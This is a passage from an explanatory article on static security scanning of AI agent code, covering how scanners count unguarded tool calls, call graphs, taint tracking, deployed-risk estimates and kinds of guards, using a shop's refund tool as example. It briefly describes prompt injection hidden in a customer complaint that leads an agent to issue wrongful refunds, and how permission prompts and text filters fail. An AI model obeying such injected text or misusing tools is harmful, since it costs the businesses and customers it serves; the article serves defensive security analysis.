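# What static scans of AI agent code can tell us about risk in deployment

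## What a code scan sees and what deployed risk is

Static analysis of AI agents examines an agent's source code and configuration, without running them, to find places where the agent could do damage. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. The tools are ordinary functions that do things like search the web, write to a database or send money. Several research groups published scanners for such programs in 2026, and scan results often reach the public as a single percentage. For example, Guarnelli's *We Scanned 16 AI Agent Repos* reported that 76% of tool calls with real-world effects had no protective check. Such a percentage describes files in a repository, but the owner of a running agent wants to know how often the agent will hurt someone and how badly.

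### Agents, tools and MCP servers

A chatbot mostly produces text for a person to read. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as running in a loop, where the model's output can trigger a tool and the tool's result can shape the model's next step. Developers usually build the loop with a framework, a library such as LangChain or CrewAI that connects a model to functions. The paper uses the term "agent program" only for source code of this kind, not for finished products such as Claude Code or agents that people assemble in a visual editor.

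A tool call with side effects changes something outside the model. Database writes, payments, refunds, file deletions and shell commands all count, but looking up an order does not.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for calling tools offered by separate programs called servers. In the project's overview (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the AI application is the "host" and creates one client for each server it connects to. A local server runs on the same machine as the application and communicates with it through standard input and output. A remote server runs elsewhere, communicates over HTTP and typically serves many clients. In both cases, the client can request a list of tools, which the application passes to the model. When the model picks a tool, the application sends the call to the right server and returns the result to the model. The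 specification page *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them on its own.

### A refund, from the model to the payment service

Take a shop whose support agent can refund customers. The relevant Python might look like this:

```python
@tool
def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount: int) -> str:
    """Refund a customer. The amount is in cents."""
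    order = db.get_order(order_id)
    stripe.Refund.create(charge=order.charge_id, amount=amount)
    return "Refund sent"
```

agent = Agent(model=MODEL, tools=[issue_refund])
```

A customer writes that her headphones arrived broken. The agent's program sends her message to the model, together with the shop's instructions and a description of `issue_refund`. The model returns structured text that names the tool and gives two arguments, order 4821 and 12,700 cents. No money has moved yet, because the model has only produced text. Framework code then parses the text, looks up the function with that name and runs it. The function fetches the order and calls a library from the payment company Stripe, which sends Stripe a request over the network. In some companies that request first passes through a gateway, a service between the agent and its tools that authenticates, filters, limits or logs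 calls. Stripe checks the shop's credential, applies any limits it has, and returns the money. The program then sends "Refund sent" to the model, which writes a reply to the customer.

If the shop puts the refund function on an MCP server instead, the client sends a message whose core is this:

```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "issue_refund",
            "arguments": {"order_id": "4821", "amount": 12700}}}
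```

In the July 2026 version of the protocol, an HTTP request that calls a tool also carries the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway can route or authorise the call without opening the message body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A company can therefore block `issue_refund` for some agents at a gateway that doesn't appear in the agents' own code.

A scanner of the shop's repository can read only some of these steps.

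| Part of the refund | Where it sits | In the agent's repository? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool description | Prompt files, function text | Usually, unless the program loads them at run time |
| Decision to refund, and the amount | Model output | No |
| Matching the tool's name to a function | Framework package | Only the line that registers the tool |
| Refund function | Agent code | Yes, unless an MCP server holds it |
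| Local MCP server | Separate program on the same machine | The launch command, and the code if the team keeps it there |
| Remote MCP server | Another machine, often another company's | Only its address |
| Gateway rules | Infrastructure settings | Only if the team stores them there |
| Credential's permissions, payment limits | Payment provider's account | No |

*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) argues that an agent's "program" no longer sits in one body of source code but is spread over prompts, tools, memories, policies and plans. Some of it does not exist before the run, since an agent may revise its own memory or instructions along the way. A scan can cover more than code, however, because configuration is also text. The scanner described in *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) parses MCP configuration files as structured data and flags, for example, a server with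 access to too much of the file system.

### Pattern matching on a syntax tree

A scanner usually parses code into an abstract syntax tree before searching it. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026), a survey of static security analyzers, describes this tree as a representation of the code's hierarchical structure whose nodes are expressions, statements and declarations. The payment line above becomes a call node, with the name `stripe.Refund.create` and two named arguments beneath it.

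Pattern matching searches that tree for a given shape. Semgrep, a widely used scanner, parses the search rule with the same parser as the program and then looks for the one tree inside the other, as Semgrep's *Stop grepping code* explains. A rule for the refund can be a single line:

```python
stripe.Refund.create(...)
```

The rule matches the call regardless of spacing or line breaks and, unlike a plain text search, skips comments that contain the same words. The agent scanner *diplomat-agent* also works on the syntax tree. Its sample output lists the function `process_refund(amount, customer_id)`, with `stripe.Refund.create()` as the effect and "NONE" for both write protection and rate limit.

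Searching code for calls to functions on a list of dangerous names is fast and easy to audit, and it yields an inventory of those calls. But someone has to list the names in advance, and the method fails when programmers move the real work into a helper function, as they very often do.

### Call graphs

```python
def _send_money(order, amount):
    stripe.Refund.create(charge=order.charge_id, amount=amount)

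@tool
def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount: int) -> str:
    order = db.get_order(order_id)
    _send_money(order, amount)
    return "Refund sent"
```

The body of the tool no longer contains a payment call, so a scanner that checks only the body reports nothing. A call graph, whose nodes are functions and whose edges are calls, solves this by letting the analyzer trace the path from `issue_refund` to `_send_money` to the payment library. Kiff, a scanner for Python agents, follows such chains for up to four steps within one file. Its documentation illustrates the need with a tool generically named `handle_request`, whose helper deletes a database. Kiff misses destructive calls that are even one import away, and lists this as its largest source of missed problems.

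Agents are harder to scan than most ordinary software because the model's output determines which tools run. The shop's code never calls `issue_refund` directly. It only lists the function in `tools=[issue_refund]`, and the framework calls it if the model's output names it. An ordinary call graph has no edge for that call, so the most dangerous function in the program can look like dead code. Wang and colleagues therefore build an Agent Dependency Graph, which adds edges for the links that a framework creates: from an agent to its tools, from one agent to another that may take over the task, and between agents through shared memory. In their example, a research agent can search the web and hand over to a second agent, which can send email once a person approves.

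No analyzer can determine from the code whether the research agent will hand over, because that depends on what the model writes. The graph contains every step the program permits, so a path from a customer's message to a payment shows that the refund could happen, but not how often it will.

### Taint tracking

A call graph shows that the payment call is reachable. It does not show who controls the amount. Compare three versions of the lines inside the tool:

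```python
# A: the model's amount goes straight to the payment call
stripe.Refund.create(charge=order.charge_id, amount=amount)

# B: the code replaces the model's amount
amount = order.total
stripe.Refund.create(charge=order.charge_id, amount=amount)

# C: the code checks the model's amount
if amount > order.total:
    raise ValueError("refund exceeds order")
stripe.Refund.create(charge=order.charge_id, amount=amount)
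```

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) argues that a pattern matcher finds the same call in three tools that run the same shell command, even though one passes on the agent's input, one overwrites the input with a constant, and one has an allowlist that may restrict it.

Taint tracking distinguishes such cases by following data. The analyzer labels values from untrusted places, called sources, and keeps the label on them as the program copies and transforms them. It reports a finding if a labelled value reaches a dangerous function, called a sink, without passing through a sanitizer, a step that makes the value safe. CodeQL's documentation page *About data flow analysis* gives the example `y = x + 1`. An analysis that follows only unchanged values stops at `x`, while taint tracking continues to `y` because whoever controls `x` influences `y`.

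In a web application, the sources are mostly form fields and other request data. For agents, *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) proposes a longer list that includes user goals, retrieved documents, the outputs of other tools and the arguments the model writes. Zhang and colleagues treat a function's parameters as sources and give a finding more weight when the function is a tool, since a model may be filling in those parameters.

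For Version B, the scan result depends heavily on the analyzer's assumptions. The model no longer sets the amount directly, but it still sets `order_id`, and the order determines the total. By default, Semgrep carries taint from a function's inputs to its output, so `order.total` would remain tainted. An analyzer that has neither the database library's code nor a model of its behaviour may stop tracking the taint at `db.get_order` and report nothing. In Version C, the model's amount does reach the payment call, and only the `if` statement limits it. A tool has to recognise that statement as a guard, meaning anything that can stop, limit or require approval for the call. Even if it does, ten identical refunds of one order would each pass the check.

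Time and memory can also limit how far a scan traces data. CodeQL distinguishes local analysis, within one function, from global analysis across the whole program, which takes more of both. Zhang and colleagues' scanner analyzes each function separately, so it would not follow the amount from `issue_refund` into `_send_money`.

### Deployed risk

Barke and Murali also use a refund as their example. Before the run, a static check can warn that the workflow can reach `issue_refund` before anything confirms that the customer returned the item. During the run, a monitor can detect that order 4821 has the status "not shipped" and block the payment. The static warning means that the configuration permits a bad refund, not that one has happened.

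Deployed risk is the expected harm from incidents per unit of use, for an agent as someone has actually configured and used it. An incident is an event in which the agent's action harmed a real party; a researcher's demonstration on a test account does not count. In symbols,

R = λ × s

where λ is the expected number of incidents per unit of use and s is their average severity. The unit can be a tool call, a completed task or a day of operation, as long as it stays the same across a comparison. Money is a natural measure of severity for refunds. Leaked medical records would need another scale.

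Some invented numbers show why the denominator matters. Two shops run identical code. One makes 200,000 refund calls a year behind a gateway that caps each refund at $50, and it issues four wrongful refunds averaging $40. Its loss is $160, or $0.0008 per call. The other makes 5,000 calls with no cap and issues one wrongful refund of $2,000, a loss of $0.40 per call. The first shop has four times as many incidents but one five-hundredth of the loss per call. A scan of the shared code would give both shops the same result.

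The word "expected" is needed because a short record can mislead. If the second shop had had no incidents in its 5,000 calls, and the calls were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true incident rate would still be about one in 1,700 calls.

### From finding to incident

Whether a scan result matters for deployed risk depends on a series of other facts. Suppose a scanner reports that `issue_refund` has no limit on the amount. This is a finding, meaning an item that a scanner has reported but nobody has checked.

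The finding is a real flaw only if the code does lack the limit, since the scanner may have failed to follow a helper function that contains it. A real flaw is exploitable if an attacker or a model error can trigger it to cause harm in a stated configuration. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a complaint that the model follows, or the model might confuse dollars with cents. Cui similarly distinguishes a sensitive operation that a scanner has matched from a vulnerability, which also depends on the permissions, exposure and protections around the operation. For the flaw to be present in the deployment, the shop must run that version with that tool switched on and no gateway cap in front of it. Finally, someone or something must trigger the flaw, and a real party must suffer a loss as a result.

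Each link can be measured, and later sections report the measurements. Reviewers can check a sample of findings against the code. Testers can try to trigger the flaws that reviewers confirm. Operators can compare the conditions a flaw requires with the versions, permissions and gateway rules they run. Incident records can provide a rate of incidents per use if someone has also counted the uses.

The shares can be multiplied only if each is a share of the cases left after the previous link. If 60% of 100 findings are real flaws, 25% of those are exploitable, and 40% of the exploitable ones are present in a given deployment, six remain. Using a share from another population, such as the exploitable fraction of all published vulnerabilities, would produce a number with no clear meaning. Getting from the count of six to R requires a rate of harm per use and a severity for each flaw, and one flaw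 in a tool that runs all day can add more to R than the other five combined.

Incidents can also happen without a corresponding scan finding. A scanner misses some flaws, so its recall, the share of real flaws it finds, limits how much of the risk its findings can account for. Other incidents involve no flaw of the kind a scanner looks for. For example, a model might misread a complaint and refund the wrong customer's order, for a permitted amount, through a function that has every intended check.

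## How scanners count unguarded tool calls

The 76% figure comes from diplomat-agent, a free scanner for Python agents by Josselin Guarnelli. Its documentation also promotes a runtime component that blocks dangerous calls and a hosted service that keeps an audit trail, so Guarnelli has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. But the code and the per-repository results are public, so readers can trace the figure back to the source files.

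### From source file to verdict

As Guarnelli describes it, the scanner reads every Python file in a repository except those in tests, migrations, examples and other folders whose code does not run in production. It searches the body of every function in those files for calls that match a list of side-effect patterns. The version used for the March 2026 results, *diplomat-agent* 0.2.0, has at least 48 patterns in 11 categories. For example, `session.commit()` counts as a database write, `requests.post()` as an HTTP write and `subprocess.run()` as a destructive command.

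If a function contains a match, the scanner searches the same function for six kinds of guard: input validation, rate limits, authentication, confirmation steps, limits on retries, and idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice. This search is pattern matching too, so the word "confirm", "approve" or "review" in the function body counts as a confirmation step. The scanner then labels the function unguarded, partially guarded, guarded, or, if it only reads data, low risk. A single recognised check takes a function out of the unguarded group, even if that check would not stop a harmful call.

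The scanner lists the refund tool from the previous section as unguarded because nothing checks the amount. Adding `if amount > order.total: raise ValueError(...)` would count as input validation. But if the developer left that check in `issue_refund` and moved the payment call into the helper `_send_money`, version 0.2.0 would list the helper as unguarded, even though every refund passes the check first. This is because version 0.2.0 does not trace calls between functions.

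The unit of this count is the function, although the posts speak of tool calls.

### The March and June scans

The March scan covered 16 open-source repositories. Guarnelli published separate figures for Skyvern, which automates web browsers; Dify, a platform for building applications on language models; and the frameworks PraisonAI and CrewAI. A later release, *diplomat-agent* 0.5.0, traces decorators and chains of up to two calls within a package, so it can detect some guards outside the function.

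| Repository | March 2026, unguarded | Version 0.5.0, unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 345 of 452 (76%) | 435 of 753 (58%) |
| Dify | 759 of 1,009 (75%) | 967 of 1,361 (71%) |
| PraisonAI | 911 of 1,028 (89%) | 1,106 of 1,281 (86%) |
| CrewAI | 273 of 348 (78%) | 317 of 425 (75%) |
| All 16 repositories | 76% | about 71% of 6,529 |

The percentage of Skyvern's functions that were unguarded fell by 18 points between the two scans, even though the number of unguarded functions rose by 90, because the total number of functions counted grew faster, from 452 to 753. Whether Skyvern appears to have become safer therefore depends on whether one tracks the percentage or the count. Some of the growth in the total may come from new code in Skyvern rather than a change in the scanner, but the published totals do not separate the two.

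*What I found scanning 3 AI agent codebases for unguarded tool calls* (Guarnelli, June 2026) reports results from a TypeScript version of the scanner. It found no guard in 553 of 669 functions, or 83%. The personal assistant OpenClaw had 332 unguarded functions out of 419, and the framework Mastra had 162 out of 185. OpenAI's agent framework had 31 out of 33 in its packages and 28 out of 32 in its example programs, which Guarnelli counted separately.

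OpenAI's packages therefore have the worst rate in the scan, at 94%. Guarnelli attributes this to guards that sit in middleware, gateways or the runtime, where the scanner cannot detect them, rather than to carelessness. The rate is also based on only 33 functions, so a single changed verdict would move it by three percentage points.

The TypeScript version never rates a function "confirmed", its top verdict, based on the code alone. That verdict requires a comment reading `checked:ok`, a convention specific to this scanner that none of the three projects uses. The scanner therefore rates all 669 functions as having either no checks or partial checks.

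### Errors in the pattern list

Guarnelli reports early mistakes in the scanner that show how easily a pattern can inflate a count. In JavaScript, `exec` can start a shell command, but every regular expression also has a method called `exec`, which only searches text. The scanner counted these text searches as shell commands in files that could also run shell commands. Correcting this removed 17 findings from the OpenClaw results.

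An early pattern for database deletions looked for objects with "db" in their names. It matched `SANDBOX_BACKEND_FACTORIES.delete()` because "sandbox" contains "db". Another pattern assumed that any function with "deploy" in its name publishes software, so it flagged `getDeployStatus` and `listDeployments`, which only look things up. Requiring an exact match removed 39 findings, mostly in Mastra, whose final list has 185 entries. Guarnelli checked ten of the 39 by hand, and all ten were false positives.

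Some names are ambiguous even when they match exactly. For example, `client.messages.create()` sends a text message if the library is from the phone company Twilio, and a prompt to a model if it is from Anthropic. The scanner now checks which library the file imports before it chooses a category.

An early audit of a sample from OpenClaw found 30% false positives. The corrections cut the OpenClaw list by 11%, from 471 functions to 419. Guarnelli gives no error rate for the corrected list.

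### What counts as a side effect

Even when a scanner matches calls correctly, its count depends on which calls are on its list. The March scan includes 464 unguarded calls to language models. These calls cost money but do not change a customer's data, so they would be counted when assessing the risk of a runaway bill but not the risk of irreversible actions.

The two scans also found different kinds of action. Database writes and deletions make up about two thirds of the unguarded category entries in March. In June, shell commands and other subprocesses are the largest category, with 486 entries, followed by file deletions with 214. The June post mentions functions that can charge a card in its opening, but its category table includes no payments, database writes, emails or messages. The rise from 76% to 83% therefore does not show that TypeScript developers are less careful than Python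 developers.

Shell commands complicate the count because some agents are built to run them. Guarnelli concedes that flagging every command in such a program is "technically correct and contextually obvious". The March post, however, recommends removing these calls rather than guarding them, which isn't possible for a coding agent. Its owner would want to know whether the commands run in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the damage), but a sandbox is not among the six kinds of guard.

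### A false-positive rate applied to Skyvern

Guarnelli estimates from manual review that 15 to 20% of the March findings are false positives, mostly generic `.save()` calls that save a configuration or a file rather than a database record. At that rate, 276 to 293 of the 345 findings for Skyvern would be real. The estimate covers the scan as a whole, so Skyvern's rate could be higher or lower.

The effect on the percentage depends on the type of error. If a function has no side effect, it should come out of both the unguarded group and the total. If the scanner missed a guard, the function should come out of the unguarded group but stay in the total, because it still has a side effect.

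| Assumption about the errors | Unguarded | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 345 | 452 | 76% |
| No real side effect, unguarded functions only | 276–293 | 383–400 | 72–73% |
| No real side effect, equally common among all functions | 276–293 | 362–384 | 76% |
| A real side effect with a guard the scanner missed | 276–293 | 452 | 61–65% |

The `.save()` errors belong in the middle rows, so the headline figure would hardly change even if a fifth of the findings were wrong. Missed guards would change it much more. Version 0.5.0 searches more widely for guards, and the jump to 58% in that version suggests that missed guards matter for Skyvern.

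Some of the `.save()` cases may not be errors. A function that overwrites a configuration file changes something outside the model, so it would stay on the list under a broader definition of side effects.

### Pooling repositories

A pooled percentage gives the most weight to the repository with the most functions. In the June scan, OpenClaw has 419 of the 669 functions and the lowest rate, 79%, so pooling gives 83%, while a plain average of the four rates gives 87%. For the four repositories in the March table, both methods give about 80%.

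The mix of frameworks and applications has a larger effect. Framework code is generic and leaves developers who build on it to add business rules such as a refund limit. Version 0.5.0 finds about 62% of functions unguarded across nine applications, which implies about 78% for the other seven repositories. This weakens Guarnelli's argument in March that the distinction made little difference, which was based on rates of 76% for Skyvern and 75% for Dify.

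The labels are themselves uncertain. The March post discusses Dify as a production application but its table calls it a platform.

### Can the model reach the function?

Diplomat-agent examines every function in the files it reads, so its total can include functions that no model can call. If the shop had a nightly job that archived old orders, the scanner would count it just as it counts `issue_refund`, even though neither a prompt injection nor a model's mistake could trigger the job.

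Agent Audit partly remedies this by giving more weight to findings inside tools. It recognises 12 ways code can register a tool. A finding inside a tool starts with a confidence of 0.90, compared with 0.55 for one in an ordinary function. If the data passes through a recognised sanitizer, the scanner multiplies the confidence by 0.20, so a finding inside a tool drops to 0.18 unless other adjustments apply. That is below the 0.30 cutoff for display. These confidence values are not probabilities, because Zhang and colleagues set them by experiment.

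Agent Audit found 40 of 42 known flaws in a benchmark its authors built, with six false positives. The general-purpose scanners Semgrep and Bandit found 10 and 11. But more than half of the flaws involve exposed credentials or MCP configuration, so the benchmark is only partly about tool calls. The recall figures also have different denominators. Bandit's reported 29.7% is 11 out of 37, and would be 26.2% out of all 42.

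AgentFlow goes further and checks whether a path exists from a prompt to a sensitive tool. Its query runs on the dependency graph described earlier and finds cases where a prompt can influence an agent, the agent can reach the tool, and the agent's data can enter the tool's arguments. Wang and colleagues applied it to 5,399 Python projects and found such paths in 238 of them, or 4.4%. Those 238 projects had 4,357 findings, about 18 each. In 129 projects, a path led to a tool that sends data out, and in 41, a path led to one that runs commands or code.

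The 4.4% can include guarded calls. The graph records approval steps and other guards, but the query as the paper defines it follows paths through them, so a tool that always requires a person's approval can still appear in the results. Two of the authors read 100 of the reports and confirmed 73. Most of the other 27 had a real path to a tool, but AgentFlow had overestimated the tool's danger, for example when it could only read a database. They also checked 100 agents with sensitive tools but no report and found nine missed risks, some of them in custom wrappers around shell commands.

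Even the number of tools counted in a project depends on the scanner. Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow and two simpler scanners, Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar, on the same 60 projects. AgentFlow identified 314 capabilities, meaning tools and other things an agent can invoke. Agent-Wiz identified 35, and Agentic Radar identified 54 but failed on 29 of the projects. The denominator for a rate of unguarded tools would therefore vary widely between scanners.

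### Why published rates range from 4% to 86%

Other scanner makers have published figures ranging from much lower than Guarnelli's to slightly higher. *Security Audit Finds RCE Risks in 6.2% of MCP Servers* (2026), by the makers of the scanner Veritensor, covers 2,023 servers from a public directory. RCE stands for remote code execution, where an attacker runs their own commands on someone else's machine. The scanner flagged 125 servers for several reasons. Only 174 of its 500 findings concern operating-system commands, while 92 concern reading secrets from the environment and 80 concern changes to databases. The share of servers with a possible route to remote code execution may therefore be smaller than the title suggests.

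cloakmaster's *We scanned 53 AI agent repos. 80% had security issues* reports results from the scanner Inkog, which found at least one problem in 42 of 53 popular repositories and a critical one in 20. The most common problem was a tool that executes code without human oversight, followed by agent loops with no exit condition. A count of unguarded tool calls would not include endless loops, though they might be expensive.

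*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison with Veritensor because it also counts MCP servers with at least one finding. Of 222 servers, 191 (86%) had one. The study combined CodeQL, 54 custom queries for the analyzer Joern, and a Cisco scanner that examined up to five files per repository. Together these tools produced 15,962 findings in 51 classes of weakness.

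| Source | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Audit Finds RCE Risks in 6.2% of MCP Servers* | Flagged tools | 10,994 tools | 3.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Projects with a path from a prompt to a sensitive tool | 5,399 projects | 4.4% |
| *Security Audit Finds RCE Risks in 6.2% of MCP Servers* | Servers with at least one finding | 2,023 servers | 6.2% |
| Guarnelli, March | Functions with a side effect and no recognised guard | Functions with a side effect | 76% |
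| cloakmaster | Repositories with at least one finding | 53 repositories | 79% |
| Guarnelli, June | Functions with a side effect and no recognised guard | 669 functions | 83% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Servers with at least one weakness | 222 servers | 86% |

Much of the gap between 6.2% and 86% comes from differences in what the studies counted. Veritensor looked for a short list of dangerous operations without a confirmation step, and for risky combinations of access. Kumar and colleagues counted any weakness that mapped to a standard catalogue. Missing authorization made up 30% of their findings and appeared in 154 of the 222 repositories. They treated every client as untrusted, so a server run on a laptop for personal use only can count as lacking authorization.

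The samples differ as well. Kumar and colleagues selected Python repositories with more than 100 stars on GitHub, while Veritensor took whatever it could download from the directory. Popular projects are often larger, which gives them more chances to produce at least one finding. If every tool had an independent 3.9% chance of being flagged, a server with five tools would have an 18% chance of at least one flag, and a server with 100 tools would have a 98% chance. In practice the flags cluster, with an average of 3.4 flagged tools on each of Veritensor's affected servers, which is why the rate per server is only slightly above the rate per tool.

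Guarnelli's denominator, unlike the others, contains only functions that already have a side effect. Veritensor's 10,994 tools, for example, include harmless ones that look up the weather or search a document. Adding harmless tools to a denominator lowers the rate without making any dangerous tool safer.

### Missing guards as defects

Diplomat-agent counts any action as guarded if it has any one of six kinds of guard. MALVAGUARD, a checker for agents that operate graphical interfaces, pairs each kind of operation with the guard it needs. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, derived the pairs from 335 confirmed failures in 40 applications. Many of these guards protect reliability rather than security. For example, after a click, the program should check that the page changed before reporting to the model that the click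 worked.

The checker searches the function around each operation, along with helper functions in the same file. On 20 further applications, it flagged 497 locations with a missing guard. One omission often triggers several warnings, so the checker merges related warnings from the same component. This left 150 reported defects, so counting locations instead would have more than tripled the total for the same code. Of the 150, 86 matched a list of 112 real defects that the researchers had compiled from bug reports, code changes and test runs, giving a precision of 57% and a recall of 77%.

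This study also covers Skyvern. The researchers confirmed a defect in one function, which performs an action in the browser and immediately reports it as completed without looking at the page again. MALVAGUARD also flagged a short pause after Skyvern presses the Escape key. This was a false alarm, because if the next attempt fails, the program returns to the model for a new plan. That recovery code did not match the pattern the checker looks for. Recall was likewise lowest for defects where the guard spans several components, and it was 100% for four types where the guard belongs right next to the operation.

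### Counting projects that have guards

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps in AI Agents* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) looked for guards rather than missing ones, and seems to have found the opposite result. The study covered 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 stars, and examined documentation, configuration and tests as well as code. Automated search and a language model found candidates, which people then verified. Of the 148 projects where an agent can run commands, 137 (93%) had some form of approval or authorization control, and 103 (70%) had a sandbox or similar isolation.

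Both results can be true because the study by Dai and colleagues counts projects, while Diplomat-agent counts functions. Suppose a project has 100 functions with side effects and one approval prompt, which sits inside one of those functions. The study would count it as a project with approval controls, and Diplomat-agent would report 99% of its functions as unguarded. The 99% is badly wrong if every call passes through that prompt, but if only one call does, the project-level result makes the project look safer than it is.

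Dai and colleagues found reasons to suspect that controls often cover only some of an agent's routes to a given power. In 152 of the 157 projects, an agent could reach similar powers by several routes, so a control on one route might not cover another. An action that needs approval in an interactive session may run without it in an automatic mode or through an API. In one project, hexstrike-ai, an unauthenticated route led to the host machine's shell, and the reviewers found no sandbox around it.

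## Deciding what counts as a guard

Diplomat-agent counts retry limits as guards but does not count sandboxes, which Dai and colleagues did count. A rate of "unguarded" calls therefore depends on what is counted as a guard, and guards differ greatly in what they would stop.

A guard can sit in any part of the system, but a reviewer should be able to name a call that it would stop, limit or hold for approval. An audit log doesn't count, because a wrongful refund goes through with or without the log. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, a group that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, recommends logging but says that logging only limits damage. Excessive agency is OWASP's term for a weakness that lets an agent do damage when its model produces unexpected or manipulated output. It ranks third on the group's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, according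 to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

Some guards are only reliability measures, which handle accidents such as a dropped connection. A security measure has to work even when someone chooses the input to defeat it. Both can lower risk in deployment, since a model's mistake may do as much harm as an attack, but a count that mixes them is a poor guide to how well an agent would resist an attacker.

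### Input validation and authentication

Input validation checks a tool's arguments against rules before the tool acts. The weakest rule checks only the type. If the framework enforces `amount: int`, it rejects the words "full refund" but accepts 99,999,999. Setting a maximum is stricter, but often the best rule compares the argument with a record that the model cannot change, such as the order total in the shop's database. Even that rule accepts some wrong arguments, such as the correct amount for the wrong order.

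Authentication checks who is making a request, and authorisation checks whether that party is allowed to do what they are requesting. *diplomat-agent* lists "auth checks" as a single kind of guard, but the difference matters for agents. The shop's agent holds a valid Stripe credential, so Stripe will authenticate its refund request no matter whose message led to it. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that acts for a less privileged party in this way. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies.

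OWASP recommends carrying out each action with the permissions of the user who asked for it. For the refund tool, this means checking that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. The customer's identity has to come from the login session, because a customer number supplied by the model would be another argument an attacker could influence.

### Rate limits, retry bounds and idempotency keys

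A rate limit caps the number of calls in a period. OWASP groups it with logging, as a measure that limits damage and gives people time to notice a problem. If the shop allows five refunds an hour, a runaway loop can make only five wrongful refunds in its first hour, but the limit doesn't stop a single wrongful refund of $2,000. If one runaway loop counts as one incident, the limit lowers the severity of incidents but not their frequency.

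Retry bounds improve reliability and save money by stopping a program from repeating a failed request forever. They have no effect on a harmful call that succeeds the first time. They also may not stop the model from repeating a failed call, because a counter inside the tool's function restarts from zero each time the model calls it.

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how idempotency keys work for payments. The client creates a key and sends it with the request. Stripe saves the result of the first request with that key. If the key arrives again, Stripe returns the saved result, or an error if the new request has different parameters. If the connection drops after a refund, the shop's program can therefore repeat the request with the same key without refunding the customer twice.

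This is also a reliability measure, but the choice of key affects what else it stops:

```python
# a new key each time the tool runs
stripe.Refund.create(charge=order.charge_id, amount=amount,
                     idempotency_key=str(uuid4()))

# the same key for every refund of the same order
stripe.Refund.create(charge=order.charge_id, amount=amount,
                     idempotency_key=f"refund-{order_id}")
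```

With a random key, the payment library can safely retry within one run of the tool, but if the model calls the tool twice, Stripe receives two different keys and treats them as two refunds. With a key based on the order, the second call has no effect until Stripe deletes the key, which it can do once the key is at least 24 hours old. Stripe then treats a reused key as new. Until then, the order-based key also blocks a legitimate second partial refund. Diplomat-agent counts idempotency keys as guards, so either version could take the refund tool off its unguarded list.

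### Human confirmation

OWASP recommends that a person approve high-impact actions. Approval can stop almost any kind of harmful call, including a valid but wrong one, if the person notices the problem. The approver also has to be the right person, because a customer who confirms her own refund protects the shop from a misunderstanding but not from a dishonest request.

People often miss dangerous commands in permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was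 about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline in attention "approval fatigue."

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall within sessions, since the stakes were the same throughout. The kind of question also seems to matter, as Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Shop staff will probably review refunds more carefully if they are asked about a few large ones a day rather than every one.

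### Allow-lists and sandboxes

An allow-list names what is permitted, such as certain recipients, commands or tools, and blocks everything else. A deny-list does the reverse. The preference for allow-lists goes back at least to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarise its principle of "fail-safe defaults" as basing access on permission rather than exclusion. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases in prompts, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Similarly, Adversa AI's GuardFall survey found text-matching command filters unreliable in 10 of 11 open-source agents, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

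An allow-list of tools does not control how the agent uses them. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, which documents a product that enforces policies on agents' tool calls, says the product does not detect made-up content passed to a permitted tool or a harmful sequence of individually permitted actions. For example, an agent allowed to read the customer database and send messages could send the database to a stranger.

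A sandbox restricts what a running program can reach, such as files and network addresses. It is useful for coding agents because nobody can list every harmful shell command in advance. It helps much less with the refund tool, which needs access to Stripe, because any damage it does would happen there. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability.

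### Tools the model never receives

If the model has no refund tool, no complaint can make it call one. OWASP recommends giving the agent fewer tools, putting fewer functions in each tool, and granting each tool fewer permissions in the systems it uses. According to its *API Reference*, Stripe offers restricted keys with granular permissions, so a shop can give an order-lookup agent a key that cannot make refunds.

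If the shop still wants automatic refunds, it can narrow the tool to `refund_returned_order(order_id)`, which takes no amount, so the model can't choose one. It could instead use `request_refund(order_id)`, which only opens a ticket for staff, so the agent can't issue the refund itself.

Scan results reflect little of the benefit of these designs, because a scanner has nothing to count when a tool does not exist. If the developer removes `issue_refund` from the agent's tools but leaves the function in the file, diplomat-agent can still count it.

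### Instructions in the prompt

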